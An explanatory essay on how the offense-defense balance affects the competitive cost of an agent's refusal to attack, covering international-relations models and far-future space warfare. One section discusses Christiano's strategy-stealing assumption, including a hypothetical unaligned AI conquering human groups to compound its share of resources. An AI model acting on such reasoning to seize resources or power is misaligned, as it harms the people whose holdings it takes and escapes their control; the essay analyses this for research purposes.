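# Offense-defense balance and the competitive cost of refusing aggression

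## What offense-defense balance and non-aggression mean

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to take something by force compared with how hard it is to keep it. A state that never attacks gives up little when taking is hard, because most of the wars it declines to start would have left it worse off, but it may give up a great deal when taking is easy. International relations theorists developed the concept to explain why states go to war. Writers on the long-term future have since used it to work out whether agents with moral scruples can compete with agents that have none.

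The simplest case has two agents, A and B, which may be states, civilizations or anything else that can own and fight over things. They start with the same wealth, technology and skill. B has committed itself never to attack first or take by force what others hold, though it will fight back if attacked. A has made no such commitment and will attack whenever it would gain by doing so. B can invest, invent, trade, fortify its borders and settle empty land just as A can, and lacks only the options that involve aggression. Whether B still holds half of everything a very long time later depends largely on how much those options are worth.

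### Measuring the balance

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) that two measures of the balance work well. One is the probability that a determined aggressor would conquer a target with similar resources. The other is the resource advantage that an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest. The probability measure applies directly to A and B because they are equals. If A would have a 5% chance of subduing B, defense is strong. The resource measure also covers unequal opponents.

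Two other political scientists, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, express the resource measure as a cost ratio, dividing what an attacker must spend on forces able to take a territory by what the defender spends on the forces protecting it. This ratio, g, is above 1 when defense is cheaper and below 1 when attack is cheaper. It can give a different result from counting soldiers or missiles. If one $3 million interceptor reliably stops one $1 million missile, the two sides need equal numbers of weapons, but the defender spends three times as much and g is about one third.

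Conditions are defense-dominant when taking a thing requires far more resources than protecting it, and offense-dominant when taking it requires far fewer. Van Evera uses "offense dominant" more loosely, to mean only that conquest is easier than usual, because he holds that conquering is almost never easier than defending. If he is right, the cases he studies (Europe since 1789, ancient China, the United States since 1789) contain few or no periods with g below 1, so they offer little direct evidence about how a restrained agent would fare in one.

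By "offense" Van Evera means taking and holding territory. A raid that flattens a city and then withdraws does not count. The definition suits the case of A and B, where A wants B's wealth for itself, but it leaves out attackers who would be content to destroy. The balance also depends on more than weapons. Van Evera includes military doctrine, geography, the social structure of states, and diplomacy, above all defensive alliances. On his account, then, B can shift the balance in its own favor by finding friends. (Some scholars doubt that so mixed a set of factors adds up to a single balance at all.)

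The offense-defense balance, g, is how many times the defender's military spending an attacker must exceed to win, while relative strength determines whether the attacker can spend that much. At g = 3, defense has the advantage, but an attacker that spends four times as much as the defender still wins. At g = 0.5, an attacker needs only a little more than half of what the defender spends. The case of A and B assumes they are equally rich to separate the effect of B's promise from the effect of wealth. If A were ten times richer, B might lose everything under almost any balance, and its promise would have little to do with the loss.

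The advantage of moving first is another separate matter, although it often grows with the ease of conquest. In Van Evera's example, a surprise attack turns a force ratio of 2 to 1 against the attacker into 2 to 1 in its favor. If conquest takes an advantage of 3 to 1, the attacker has gained little, because it still cannot conquer. If conquest takes only 1.5 to 1, the surprise decides the war. But a first strike can be valuable even when conquest is out of reach. Suppose two island states have fleets anchored within range of each other, and neither has an army that could land and hold the other's island. Whichever fires first sinks the other's ships but still cannot conquer it. Second-strike capability, the ability to hit back after absorbing a first strike, reduces the advantage of striking first, and an agent like B can have it without breaking its word.

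Van Evera's article is mostly about war, which he argues is far more likely when conquest is easy or when people believe it is, even wrongly. But his explanation of why states expand bears closely on B. He argues that easy conquest makes resources more "cumulative": a state can use a small gain to win a larger one, and a small loss is harder to reverse. He quotes Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article he treats as the classic work on the subject. Jervis wrote that when offense has the advantage, a state that does not try to grow will struggle to keep even the power it already has, which is the same worry raised about B. Jervis was explaining what pushes ordinary states to expand, though, and did not measure what a state loses by refusing.

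### Non-aggression, pacifism and the cost of restraint

The phrase "non-aggression principle" comes mainly from libertarian political thought, where it prohibits starting or threatening forceful interference with people or their property. The version used here is narrower, because it concerns what an agent does and makes no general claim about what governments may tax or regulate. It is also more demanding, because the agent must keep to it even when breaking it would benefit the agent. B is restrained because it would not attack even if A's territory were undefended, whereas a state that avoids war because it looks unprofitable is only prudent. Versions of the principle differ over pre-emption, threats and help for third parties, but all of them permit an agent to defend itself against an attack in progress.

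Pacifism is another position, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism* describes versions ranging from opposition to war to rejection of all violence. Absolute pacifists hold that war and violence are always wrong. The philosopher Michael Allen Fox accepts that his own strong version rules out even military action to protect people from severe and systematic human-rights abuses. Most pacifists favor active nonviolent resistance, though Tolstoy recommended enduring violence submissively. The just war tradition, by contrast, holds that injustice can entitle its victims to fight back.

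B can buy weapons and use them on an invader, so each rise in g makes B safer for the same money. An absolute pacifist may protect itself with walls or distance, or by shaming or persuading an invader, but cheap and effective defensive weapons do not help it because it will not fire them. An argument that restraint is only a small disadvantage because defense is strong therefore gives almost no support to pacifism, and the hardships of pacifists are poor evidence about how B would fare.

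The cost of restraint is what a restrained agent loses compared with an otherwise identical agent that is willing to attack. Suppose A invades B, a restrained agent, and takes a third of its land. A might have taken just as much if B had been willing to attack, so the cost includes only the land B would have kept or gained through that willingness.

In symbols, let v(p) be the share of resources that an agent ends up with if it follows plan p. Then

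cost of restraint = (highest v(p) among all plans) − (highest v(p) among plans without aggression).

B's twin can follow any plan that B can, so the cost cannot be negative as long as everyone else's behavior stays the same. The cost is zero whenever the best plan contains no attack.

Other agents may behave differently if they know of B's promise. If A knows that B will never strike first, A can leave its own borders thinly guarded and put the resources it saves into growth or weapons, which puts B at a greater disadvantage. But the promise may also help B. In a security dilemma, the steps that one side takes to protect itself make others less safe, and they arm in response. Neighbors that believe B's promise have less reason to arm against it, and some may prefer it as an ally. In principle, this could make B better off than its twin. How much B benefits depends on whether others can verify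 the promise.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The long-term version of the question also needs the strategy-stealing assumption. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagines a world where humans control 99% of resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals are not the ones people wanted it to have, controls 1%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources then end up serving human ends, on average. The argument for this, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, relies on symmetry. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and equally good at gaining influence, then neither the AI nor any human group has an edge over the others. Each can therefore expect 1% of the total, and the humans together can expect 99%.

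The symmetry holds only under the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that people can decide later what to use the influence for, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. The word "stealing" comes from combinatorial game theory and means making use of an opponent's plan. The assumption concerns which strategies are available from the start. It does not recommend waiting to see what a rival does and then imitating it, which would be useless against a knockout blow.

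Christiano argues for the assumption on the grounds that most influence comes from resources, and that methods of gathering resources rarely depend on what the resources are for. An aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and use the profits for different ends. He calls the assumption a good enough approximation to act on, without claiming it is strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may not learn to align AI at all.

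Christiano covers unwillingness to attack under the last of the eleven, "Other preferences", which includes everything people care about besides long-run influence. His main example is spending. If the AI devotes all its resources to shaping the future and humans devote a tenth of theirs, the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He regards this as a one-time advantage that leaves the basic dynamics intact. He is less comfortable with preferences about how to acquire resources, because an agent without such scruples could pull ahead. He writes that strong scruples probably do break the assumption "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous."

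Refusing to conquer is worth treating separately from overspending on the present, because overspending sets a group back once by some factor, while refusing to conquer may set it back repeatedly. Suppose the AI can take over one of the 99 groups and keep nine tenths of that group's wealth after paying for the war. It now holds 1.9%, nearly twice as much as any remaining group, which makes the next war easier. Van Evera makes the same point about cumulative resources on a smaller scale. A human group could have kept pace only if it had been willing to conquer too.

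The other 98 groups could come to the victim's aid, and together they would have far more resources than the AI. Christiano allows for this exception, and it is a strong one in his example, where 99% of resources are on one side. But it is in tension with non-aggression, because crushing an unscrupulous agent before it has attacked anyone is itself an attack. Waiting until it has attacked is consistent with the principle, but help may arrive too late if conquest is quick and takes few resources. The exception also doesn't apply to two equal agents like A and B, who have no majority to call on.

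Christiano expects complications of this kind to be mostly small, though he says he is not confident. His reason is that people's short-term preferences will mostly be compatible with "defense and resource acquisition". This argument depends on those two activities being enough for an agent to stay competitive. If they are, the agent loses little by refusing to attack. In an offense-dominant world, however, an agent may not be able to defend its resources, and Christiano's argument does not rule out such a world.

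In a second item on his list, a group with 1% of the world's resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it receives half, and the majority has no way to copy the threat. Strategy-stealing would fail here too, but it would fail even if the majority had no scruples, so this case adds nothing to the cost of restraint as defined above.

In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains strategy-stealing with a utilitarian who competes against a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary agent that wants only to make paperclips. The two behave identically until the very end, when the utilitarian turns its resources into happiness and the maximizer turns its resources into paperclips. Carlsmith then lists ways this picture could be wrong. One is deontological constraints, which are rules against certain kinds of act whatever good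 the act might do. The paperclip maximizer may be willing to "lie, cheat, steal" where a good agent is not. Carlsmith leaves open how much this would handicap the good agent, and he worries more about "locust-like" values, which treat growth and consumption as ends in themselves.

Carlsmith extends Christiano's remark by explaining where the handicap comes from. Some of the competitive disadvantages of good values are technical, because it may be hard to get an AI to pursue something as difficult to measure as goodness. Better engineering could remove those. But a constraint against attacking is part of the values themselves, so an AI that served B perfectly would still refuse to attack, and B would still be at a disadvantage. Carlsmith also distinguishes this kind of disadvantage from arms races and other contests that leave every participant worse off. All the parties to an arms race would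 gain from agreeing to stop, which gives them some hope of reaching an agreement, whereas an agent that gains from attacking its restrained neighbor has no such motive to stop.

In answer to a question, Carlsmith conceded that a constraint is a handicap only against rivals who lack it. An agent with bad aims may have scruples of its own. He also noted that the strategy-stealing assumption grew out of a broadly consequentialist tradition, which judges acts by their results. The assumption comes most naturally to people who expect every serious competitor to use the same means, an expectation that B does not fit.

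But lacking an option is a disadvantage only when the option is worth using. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk defined defense dominance in space as a condition in which whoever reaches some resources first can defend them with little effort against others who want them. The commenter put acts that only destroy in a separate category, much as Van Evera leaves out raids. Suppose defense is dominant in this sense. A could attack the star systems that B has settled, but it would use more resources than it gained, so a sensible A would use them to settle new systems instead. B can do the same, so its promise rules out only things that A would not have done anyway.

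The claim to test is therefore that restraint breaks the strategy-stealing assumption only to the extent that attacking is worthwhile. To be worthwhile, an attack must gain more resources than it uses, and more than those resources would have produced in peaceful use. A low g makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since an attacker can win a war with few resources and still gain little.

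## How the cost of never attacking changes with the balance

Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on g and on how much of the prize survives the war. A small model illustrates this, but it is not a published result, and its round numbers are not based on data.

### The price of deterrence

Imagine a holder, which could be a state, a settlement or anyone else who owns things, with 1 unit of wealth. It spends d on defense and has 1 − d left for everything else. An attacker has to spend g × d to overcome the defense, and that money is gone whatever happens next. The war also destroys some of what the attacker came for. The surviving prize, s, is the fraction of the victim's remaining wealth (the 1 − d) that the conqueror can still use afterwards. An attack pays when

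s(1 − d) > g × d

so a holder that wants to make attack unprofitable must spend at least

d = s / (s + g).

If half the prize survives (s = 0.5), a holder can deter attack with 4.8% of its wealth at g = 10, 33% at g = 1, and 83% at g = 0.1, which leaves only 17% for everything else. These percentages depend only on the ratio of g to s, so halving the surviving prize protects a holder as much as doubling the attacker's costs.

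An agent willing to attack would bear the same crushing 83% burden, because it needs the same d to deter neighbors that might attack it. B and its twin are equally poor at g = 0.1, so the burden doesn't come from restraint. The exception is a world in which A has nobody to fear except B and believes B's promise. A would then not have to spend d, and B would fall behind by that amount.

The most similar published condition comes from McGuire's economic model of how many sovereign states exist. In *Property distribution and configurations of sovereign states*, McGuire (2002) argues that every country must ensure that capturing it would take either more resources than any aggressor has or more than the country is worth to the aggressor. The small model covers only the second case, because it assumes that the attacker always has enough resources.

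Deterrence is also harder in McGuire's model than in the small model, where some level of defense deters attack at any g above zero. McGuire's countries have to meet their people's basic needs first, and at the start they can pay for arms only out of the current year's surplus, whereas a conqueror collects the victim's surplus for years to come. If a conqueror values that stream at three times the annual surplus, a victim that spends its whole surplus on arms can deter a rich attacker only if g is at least 3. The small model is therefore too optimistic about holders who have valuable futures and little to spend now. But McGuire notes that a conqueror may lose trade with its victim and with others, and that richer attackers have more trade to lose. He leaves this out of his basic model, but it would make conquest less attractive as the world gets richer.

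In some models, everyone can be safe at once. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, distinguish offensive weapons from fortifications and examine whether there can be an equilibrium in which no one builds offensive weapons and all property is secure. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing plans alone. B would lose nothing by its promise in this equilibrium, since its twin would not attack either.

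### What restraint costs

Refusing to attack is a disadvantage in the model only when some holder is worth attacking. Suppose A, B, and eight weak holders have 1 unit each, and each weak holder spends only 0.1 on defense. B defends itself well enough that A leaves it alone. With g = 0.5 and s = 0.5, A gains 0.45 units from conquering one weak holder and uses up 0.05, for a net gain of 0.40. After eight conquests, A has 4.2 units and B, which attacks no one, still has 1.

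At g = 10, A would use up a full unit in the same conquest and gain 0.45. No attack yields a net gain, so A and B stay equal. Taking a weak holder breaks even at g = 4.5. The table gives the outcome at several cost ratios, with s = 0.5 throughout.

| Cost ratio (g) | Defense needed to deter attack | A's final wealth | B's share of surviving wealth | B's wealth as a percentage of A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
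| 10 | 4.8% | 1.0 | 10% | 100% |
| 3 | 14% | 2.2 | 31% | 45% |
| 1 | 33% | 3.8 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 4.2 | 19% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 4.5 | 18% | 22% |

B already loses a lot by refusing to attack at g = 3, where defense has a clear advantage, because the weak holders spend too little on defense to benefit much from that advantage. If all eight spent 14% of their wealth on defense instead of 10%, A would leave them alone and B would lose nothing by keeping its promise. The same is true at g = 0.1 if everyone spends 83%, although few holders could sustain that for long. So a low g hurts B mainly because it makes adequate defense so expensive that many of B's neighbors go without it.

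Below g = 1, further reductions in the resources needed to attack make little difference to A. Its wars already use few resources, and its gains are limited by how much of the prize survives them. If only a tenth of the prize survived, A would finish with 1.3 units at g = 0.5 instead of 4.2, and the break-even point would drop to g = 0.9. Restraint could then bring no competitive disadvantage even where attack takes slightly fewer resources than defense.

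A could also have invested its war budget peacefully. If that would have doubled the money, an attack has to bring in twice what it costs, and the break-even point with s = 0.5 falls from 4.5 to 2.25. Good opportunities for peaceful growth therefore reduce what A loses by never attacking, at least while they last.

### Measuring the loss

B still has its 1 unit. At g = 0.5, its share of total wealth has risen from 10% to 19%, because the wars cut the total from 10 units to 5.2. B is worse off only relative to A, which began with the same wealth and now has more than four times as much.

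Which of these matters depends on what B wants and on what happens next. If B wants a decent life for its own people and can count on being left alone, its absolute holdings are what matter, and it can accept what it loses by never attacking at almost any value of g.

Share, which Christiano's strategy-stealing argument tracks, matters more to an agent that cares how all the world's resources end up being used. But a rising share can mislead. B's share is higher at g = 3 than at g = 0.5 only because A wastes more on its wars, and B gains nothing from the waste. It is better to compare B with its twin, which would have joined in. If A and the twin took four weak holders each at g = 0.5, both would end up with 2.6 units, or half of everything. The cost of restraint, as defined earlier, is therefore 31 percentage points of the total (50% less 19%), even though B's share went up.

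B's standing relative to A matters when the two will fight, bargain or race each other again. In the small model, a richer A is no more dangerous to B, because A attacks only for profit and B's defenses make attack unprofitable. The assumption that A attacks only for profit favors B. With 4.2 units, A can afford wars that would once have bankrupted it, so B has lost the protection that McGuire calls making conquest unaffordable. B would need that protection if A ever became willing to fight at a loss.

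Relative standing can also matter without another war. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) applies evolutionary reasoning to small sets of players, such as the countries of one region. Players with preferences that are stable under selection reject some peaceful divisions that they would accept in the ordinary equilibrium. If this kind of competition had shaped A's preferences, A might attack at cost ratios where the small model predicts peace.

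The small model also has only one round, whereas *Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) follows a potential predator family and its prey over many generations. The prey can fortify but does not attack, which puts it in B's position. While the predator is relatively poor, the prey does better to tolerate some theft than to devote enough resources to deter it fully. But over the generations, the prey's property becomes less secure and it accumulates capital more slowly, while the predator's inherited wealth grows. Eventually a generation of prey does better to deter theft fully, but it then accumulates capital more slowly than its ancestors did when they tolerated theft.

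B can make a sensible choice in each generation and still end up facing a much richer rival. It is harder to tell how much B loses by never stealing, because the model has no otherwise identical prey that can steal back.

### When easier conquest leaves states better off

Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, studies two states under anarchy, meaning that no government stands above them. Each chooses how much to arm and then whether to attack. Peace lasts if each state arms enough to make attacking it not worthwhile. Fearon uses this arms spending to measure the peacetime cost of anarchy, since resources spent on weapons can't be consumed or invested. His measure plays the same role as d, and a restrained state pays it as other states do.

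B may also do worse in bargaining. In Fearon's model, the two states bargain over disputed issues, and their arms determine their bargaining power. A rival that knows B will never attack might discount B's arms, and B could then get less than half of what is in dispute even without a war. Fearon's states are all free to attack, so his model doesn't settle how large this loss would be. He also focuses on when peace can hold and how good it is, and says less about what happens when it fails.

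In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe extend Fearon's model to war. They conclude that as offense gains the advantage, the welfare of states first falls and then rises. States do best when defense is strong, second best when offense is strong, and worst in between.

Their two states have identical resources and preferences. The winner of a war takes everything in dispute, gains whatever value it places on the other's territory, and never needs to arm again. The loser gets nothing from then on. If the attacker has arms a and the defender has arms b, the attacker's chance of winning is

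m × a / (m × a + b).

The number m measures offensive advantage. At m = 1/3, the attacker needs three times the defender's arms to have an even chance of winning, so m is roughly the inverse of g.

When m is low, modest arms are enough to keep the peace. As m rises, each state has to arm more heavily to deter the other, and both get poorer. Past some point, no affordable level of arms deters attack, and war is the only equilibrium.

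From there, making offense stronger still improves matters for two reasons. First, extra arms add less to the chance of winning. When forces are equal, a little more spending raises that chance in proportion to m/(1 + m)², which is 0.25 at m = 1 but only 0.08 at m = 10, where being the attacker matters far more than having the bigger army. States therefore put less of their wealth into the war, provided they care enough about the present. Second, wars get shorter. Bressler and colleagues treat a war as a series of operations costing k each, and assume that an operation ends in stalemate with probability 1/(m + 1). The expected cost of the war is then k(m + 1)/m, which is 2k at m = 1 and 1.1k at m = 10. (The fraction is upside down in their combined formula, but the two formulas behind it give this result.) At m = 0.1 a war would cost 11k, but states usually stay at peace there.

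The middle of the offense-defense balance combines the drawbacks of both ends. Any peace requires heavy arming, and the wars that break out are large and slow. A sudden jump in offensive advantage can therefore raise total welfare by replacing an expensive peace with one quick war, after which nobody needs to arm.

Napoleon's campaigns illustrate the mechanism. In 1805 he invaded Austria with 210,000 men and occupied Vienna in just over two months. In 1806 he attacked Prussia with 160,000 and took Berlin in 19 days. Bressler and colleagues argue that short distances and rich farmland, which let his armies live off the land, favored these attacks. Russia had neither, and for the invasion of 1812 he spent months assembling 685,000 men. Most of them died, deserted or became prisoners. The contrast fits the theory, though the three wars differed in many other ways and Bressler and colleagues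 chose them to illustrate it.

The finding concerns the two states' combined welfare, which can rise even if one of them disappears. When offense is strong and conquest is worthwhile, both states in the model attack at once and each has a 50% chance of winning. If B refuses to attack, A attacks and B has to defend. With equal arms, B's chance of survival is then 1/(1 + m), which is 25% at m = 3 and 9% at m = 10, so the outcome that is second best for the average state is the worst one for B.

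This may overstate B's handicap, because in the model whoever attacks first also attacks in every later operation. Bressler and colleagues mention an alternative in which the initiative changes hands at random after the first operation. B would then be at a disadvantage only in that first operation, though at high m there may well be no second one.

The simplest version of the model has four situations, and only one combines strong offense with profitable conquest. The model does not include a state that has ruled out attacking, but its payoffs imply what would happen to such a state if an equally armed rival believed its promise not to attack.

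| Situation | Side with the advantage | Does attacking a peaceful neighbor pay? | Effect of B's promise on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive war | Attacker | Yes | Harmful, because A attacks and B defends at poor odds |
| Rope-a-dope | Defender | Yes | Helpful, because A attacks and B defends at good odds |
| Security dilemma | Attacker | No | Helpful, because A no longer has a reason to attack out of fear |
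| Stable deterrence | Defender | No | None, because neither side wants to attack |

The rope-a-dope case is named after Muhammad Ali's tactic of letting George Foreman tire himself out by punching. In this case, peace is so unattractive that each state would attack a passive neighbor, but each would rather be attacked than attack. B's promise never to attack guarantees it the defender's role, which it prefers, although it still has to fight a war it might lose. In the security dilemma, if A doubts the promise, it may strike out of fear and catch B in the weaker position.

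War can also cause such large losses that even certain victory is worse than peace. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition, and they think nuclear weapons may have created it for a large part of the world. In the small model, it holds when s is close to zero. Nobody then gains by attacking, whatever the cost ratio, so restraint is no disadvantage.

That protection assumes that A can tell in advance whether a victory would be Pyrrhic. If A misjudges this, it can attack B even though both will end up worse off. Leaders have often expected quick wins and got long wars of attrition, as Austria-Hungary did in Serbia in 1914 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980.

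The model has only two states, so A has no weak neighbors to absorb while B stays out, and B has no allies. It also treats the two states as identical, although B differs from A by definition. *War or peace?* (2006) criticizes older theories of anarchy for similarly giving all actors the same preferences. It instead assumes a mix of moderates, who most want mutual cooperation, and dominators, who would rather exploit others.

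Jackson and Morelli's model in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (2007) produces such variety from states that start out alike. Two countries choose their arms and then decide whether to go to war. The victor gains only a fraction of the loser's future output, which is much like the surviving prize s. When the cost of war is moderate, every equilibrium includes three levels of arms. Doves are lightly armed and never attack, but are sometimes attacked. Hawks sometimes attack and are never attacked. Deterrents choose a level in between to deter hawks from attacking them.

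The countries choose among these levels at random, and a player that randomizes must expect the same payoff from each option, or it would drop the worse ones. A dove therefore does as well as a hawk on average, because what it saves on arms makes up for its losses from attacks. This is only partly encouraging for B, because a country that plays dove this year might play hawk next year, and its rivals have to allow for that. If they know that B will be a dove every year, they can arm just enough to beat it. B would probably do better to arm as a deterrent, which its promise allows.

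### How much a material lead counts

The ratio g doesn't capture how much a side gains by being stronger than its opponent. Hirshleifer (1995) calls this decisiveness in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*. A common formula sets the odds between two sides equal to the ratio of their fighting efforts raised to a power r. If A puts in twice as much effort as B, A's odds are 1.4 to 1 at r = 0.5, 2 to 1 at r = 1 and 8 to 1 at r = 3.

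Hirshleifer's contestants divide their effort between producing things and fighting to acquire or defend them. He finds that anarchy can last only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum needed for survival. Otherwise it may give way to hierarchy, in which someone rules, or to what he calls amorphy. In a book chapter of the same title (1996), he compares amorphy to the open sea, where fish eat on the move and defend no territory.

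*The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) puts the breakdown point in Hirshleifer's model at r = 1. A rough calculation shows that repeated fighting shrinks a lead when r is below 1 and widens it when r is above 1. Suppose two sides repeatedly fight over everything they own, each putting the same fraction of its wealth into the fight, and divide the total according to the odds. If A starts with the 4.2 to 1 lead it built up earlier, that lead shrinks to 2.0, then 1.4, then 1.2 at r = 0.5. At r = 2, it grows to 18 and then to 311.

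B benefits less from low decisiveness than an ordinary contestant would. Between ordinary contestants in this example, low decisiveness lets the lead fade because the poorer side keeps taking wealth from the richer one. B may recover what A stole from it, but it can't seize what A took from the eight weak holders, so the gap stays at 4.2 to 1 unless B grows faster by peaceful means. High decisiveness hurts B as much as it would an ordinary contestant, since A's lead then counts heavily in any later war between them.

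The survival minimum can also hurt B. At g = 0.1 and s = 0.5, deterrence leaves a holder with 17% of its wealth. If B needs 20% to keep its people alive, it can't spend enough to deter anyone, while an aggressor in the same position might cover its expenses through conquest.

Hirshleifer's threshold does not hold in every model. His own model treats each contestant as a single decision-maker. Hausken instead models groups whose members would rather leave the fighting to others, and finds that production and fighting can coexist stably even when r is above 1. Jackson and Morelli find that wars become less frequent as arms count for more, because countries are more likely to choose arms levels that offset each other. But the contestants in both models are free to attack, and neither result shows that B could rely on a standoff once A had absorbed its neighbors.

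## The view that defense will dominate and restraint will be cheap

Many people who think about the far future expect defense to have a large advantage once civilizations have spread through space. Carlsmith said in his talk that people often tell him they are confident of this, and that their confidence surprises him. The most detailed argument for it is *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, a November 2025 essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Rob Wiblin of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours presented the argument to a wider audience in 2026. Both conclude that an attacker would probably use more resources in an intergalactic war than it could gain by winning. If they are right, a civilization that promised never to attack would give up almost nothing worthwhile.

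They imagine a war between two mature civilizations, each of which uses the resources of a whole galaxy and has nothing useful left to invent. The defender lives in the Milky Way and the attacker in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. That is close for galaxies, which helps the attacker. The two sides' resources are within a factor of about ten of each other, and neither side can travel or send signals faster than light. Millidge warns that he is not a physicist and may have details wrong, so the numbers below include some checks on his. Wiblin follows Millidge's reasoning closely, so their agreement should not count as two independent opinions.

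### Lasers

A laser beam gives no warning, because it travels as fast as any news of it could. Space between galaxies is so empty that the beam would lose little energy on the way. The power would come from Dyson spheres, which are swarms of light collectors around stars. Wiblin says that if an attacker could coordinate enough of them, it could deliver 10^35 watts (the output of about 260 million Suns) to one planet-sized target.

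Wiblin puts the energy needed to blow Earth apart at about 10^32 joules and says that the beam would do it in a few microseconds. His own figures give about a millisecond. A bigger problem is that laser beams spread. At a distance L, a laser with wavelength λ and an aperture D meters wide makes a spot of radius

r = 1.22 × λ × L / D.

Millidge describes apertures thousands of kilometers across and spots of a few hundred kilometers. But at a wavelength of 1 micrometer, a beam from a 1,000 km aperture in Andromeda would spread to a spot 29 million km in radius by the time it reached Earth. Earth would catch only one part in 20 million of the light, so blowing the planet apart would take about 13 hours, using a more exact figure of 2.2 × 10^32 joules for the energy required.

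A larger laser would solve the problem. An aperture of roughly 100 million km, about two thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun, would shrink the spot to a radius of 300 km, and a Dyson sphere could be that wide. Millidge already assumes that mature civilizations have telescope arrays 100 times as wide as the Earth-Sun distance. These could resolve details 1 km wide in the next galaxy, a figure that does agree with the formula. An anonymous online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, also objects that Millidge's laser is too small, but its proposed aperture of 10^14 to 10^15 meters is at least a thousand times larger than its own formula requires.

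So the error matters little for a planet. Everyone on the surface would die long before the 13 hours were up, and they would learn of the attack only when it began. The same is true of anything else on a predictable path, including Dyson spheres and whatever a civilization has built around the black hole at the center of its galaxy.

Moving targets are much harder to hit. The attacker sees each target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Suppose a habitat changes its speed by 1 meter per second, a slow walking pace, just after the light the attacker sees has left it. Five million years later, it could be 160 billion km from where the attacker expects it, about a thousand times the distance from Earth to the Sun. Even with the overly wide spot from the 1,000 km laser, the attacker would have to cover about 30 million separate positions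 to be sure of hitting it.

Widening the beam doesn't help, because the same energy then covers a larger area and does less damage at each point. The time needed depends on the total area to burn. Vaporizing a steel wall one meter thick takes about 6 × 10^10 joules per square meter. At 10^35 watts, the attacker would need half a day to deliver that much energy everywhere one habitat might be. If the habitat had changed its speed by 1 km per second, this would take about 1,500 years, and a civilization might have billions of habitats. Sweeping the whole face of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across would take about 13 billion years, roughly the present age of the universe. If the walls were only a centimeter thick, the sweep would take 130 million years, but the habitats would keep moving in the meantime.

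### Relativistic projectiles

A relativistic projectile carries sensors and small thrusters, so in the last tens of thousands of years of its flight it can survey the defender's galaxy, choose a target and steer toward it. It needs no explosive, because at 90% of the speed of light each kilogram has a kinetic energy of about 1.2 × 10^17 joules, equal to 28 megatons of TNT.

The attacker has to supply all that energy at launch, and the projectile arrives later than the light from its launch. A defender who sees the launch therefore has a warning time of

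L/v − L/c,

where v is the projectile's speed and c is the speed of light. At 0.9c this comes to about 278,000 years, which Millidge and Wiblin round down to 250,000. The attacker can shorten the warning by launching faster, but only by spending more energy.

| Speed of projectile | Launch energy per kilogram (joules) | Warning if the defender sees the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1.4 × 10^16 | 2.5 million years |
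| 0.9c | 1.2 × 10^17 | 278,000 years |
| 0.99c | 5.5 × 10^17 | 25,000 years |
| 0.999c | 1.9 × 10^18 | 2,500 years |

These are the longest possible warnings because they require the defender to see the launch, which it may well miss. Millidge accepts that an attacker could hide the launch among other activity in a busy galaxy and keep the projectile cold and dark in flight. If the defender spots the projectile later, the same formula gives the warning, with L as the projectile's distance when spotted. For a projectile at 0.9c, the warning is 111 years at 1,000 light-years, about 41 days at one light-year, and 400 seconds at one light-hour.

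A projectile from another galaxy would be harder to keep dark near the end of its trip. Gas in the Milky Way's disk averages roughly one atom per cubic centimeter. At 90% of the speed of light, collisions with this gas would heat each square meter of the projectile's front at about 50 kilowatts, enough to bring a solid body to several hundred degrees Celsius. Between galaxies, where gas is around a million times thinner, the projectile could stay very cold. A defender is therefore much more likely to get years of warning than hundreds of thousands of years.

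Millidge's main point about projectiles is that the defender only needs to make them miss, not destroy them. The defender can blind a projectile's sensors with a laser and push it slightly off course. Space is nearly empty, so a projectile that misses its target will probably hit nothing else.

The anonymous critique objects that this takes far more than a nudge. Its example is a projectile with a mass of 10^9 kg, the size of a small asteroid, which has to miss by 100 km and is 4,000 seconds from impact. A brief push must give it a sideways speed of 25 meters per second. If the push comes only from the pressure of absorbed light, the energy required is

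γ × m × 25 m/s × c,

where m is the mass and γ is a relativistic correction equal to 2.3 at this speed. The result is about 2 × 10^19 joules, the yield of several thousand large hydrogen bombs. But the attacker spent about 10^26 joules on the launch, roughly 7 million times as much. The mass cancels out of this comparison, so making projectiles larger or smaller doesn't change the ratio. The defender could do better still by boiling material off one side of the projectile. If the vapor leaves at 10 km per second, it can in the ideal case provide the same push for about 3 × 10^14 joules.

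The projectile can use its thrusters to steer back. With a tenth of its mass as propellant and the same exhaust speed, it could cancel a sideways push about 18 times as large as the one in the example. The defender would then need about 20 times more light, but the launch would still have used several hundred thousand times as much energy as the defense. A projectile with blinded sensors could not detect which way to steer.

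Aiming the defensive laser is harder than powering it. At 0.9c, a projectile follows close behind its own light. In the critique's example, the projectile is one light-hour away, but a sensor at the target would see it there only 400 seconds before impact. To hit it at that distance, a laser at the target must fire when the latest image still shows the projectile 19 light-hours away. The projectile takes 20 hours to fly between those two points. In that time, a steady sideways acceleration of a thousandth of Earth's gravity could carry it about 26,000 km from its predicted path, using roughly 15% of its mass as propellant.

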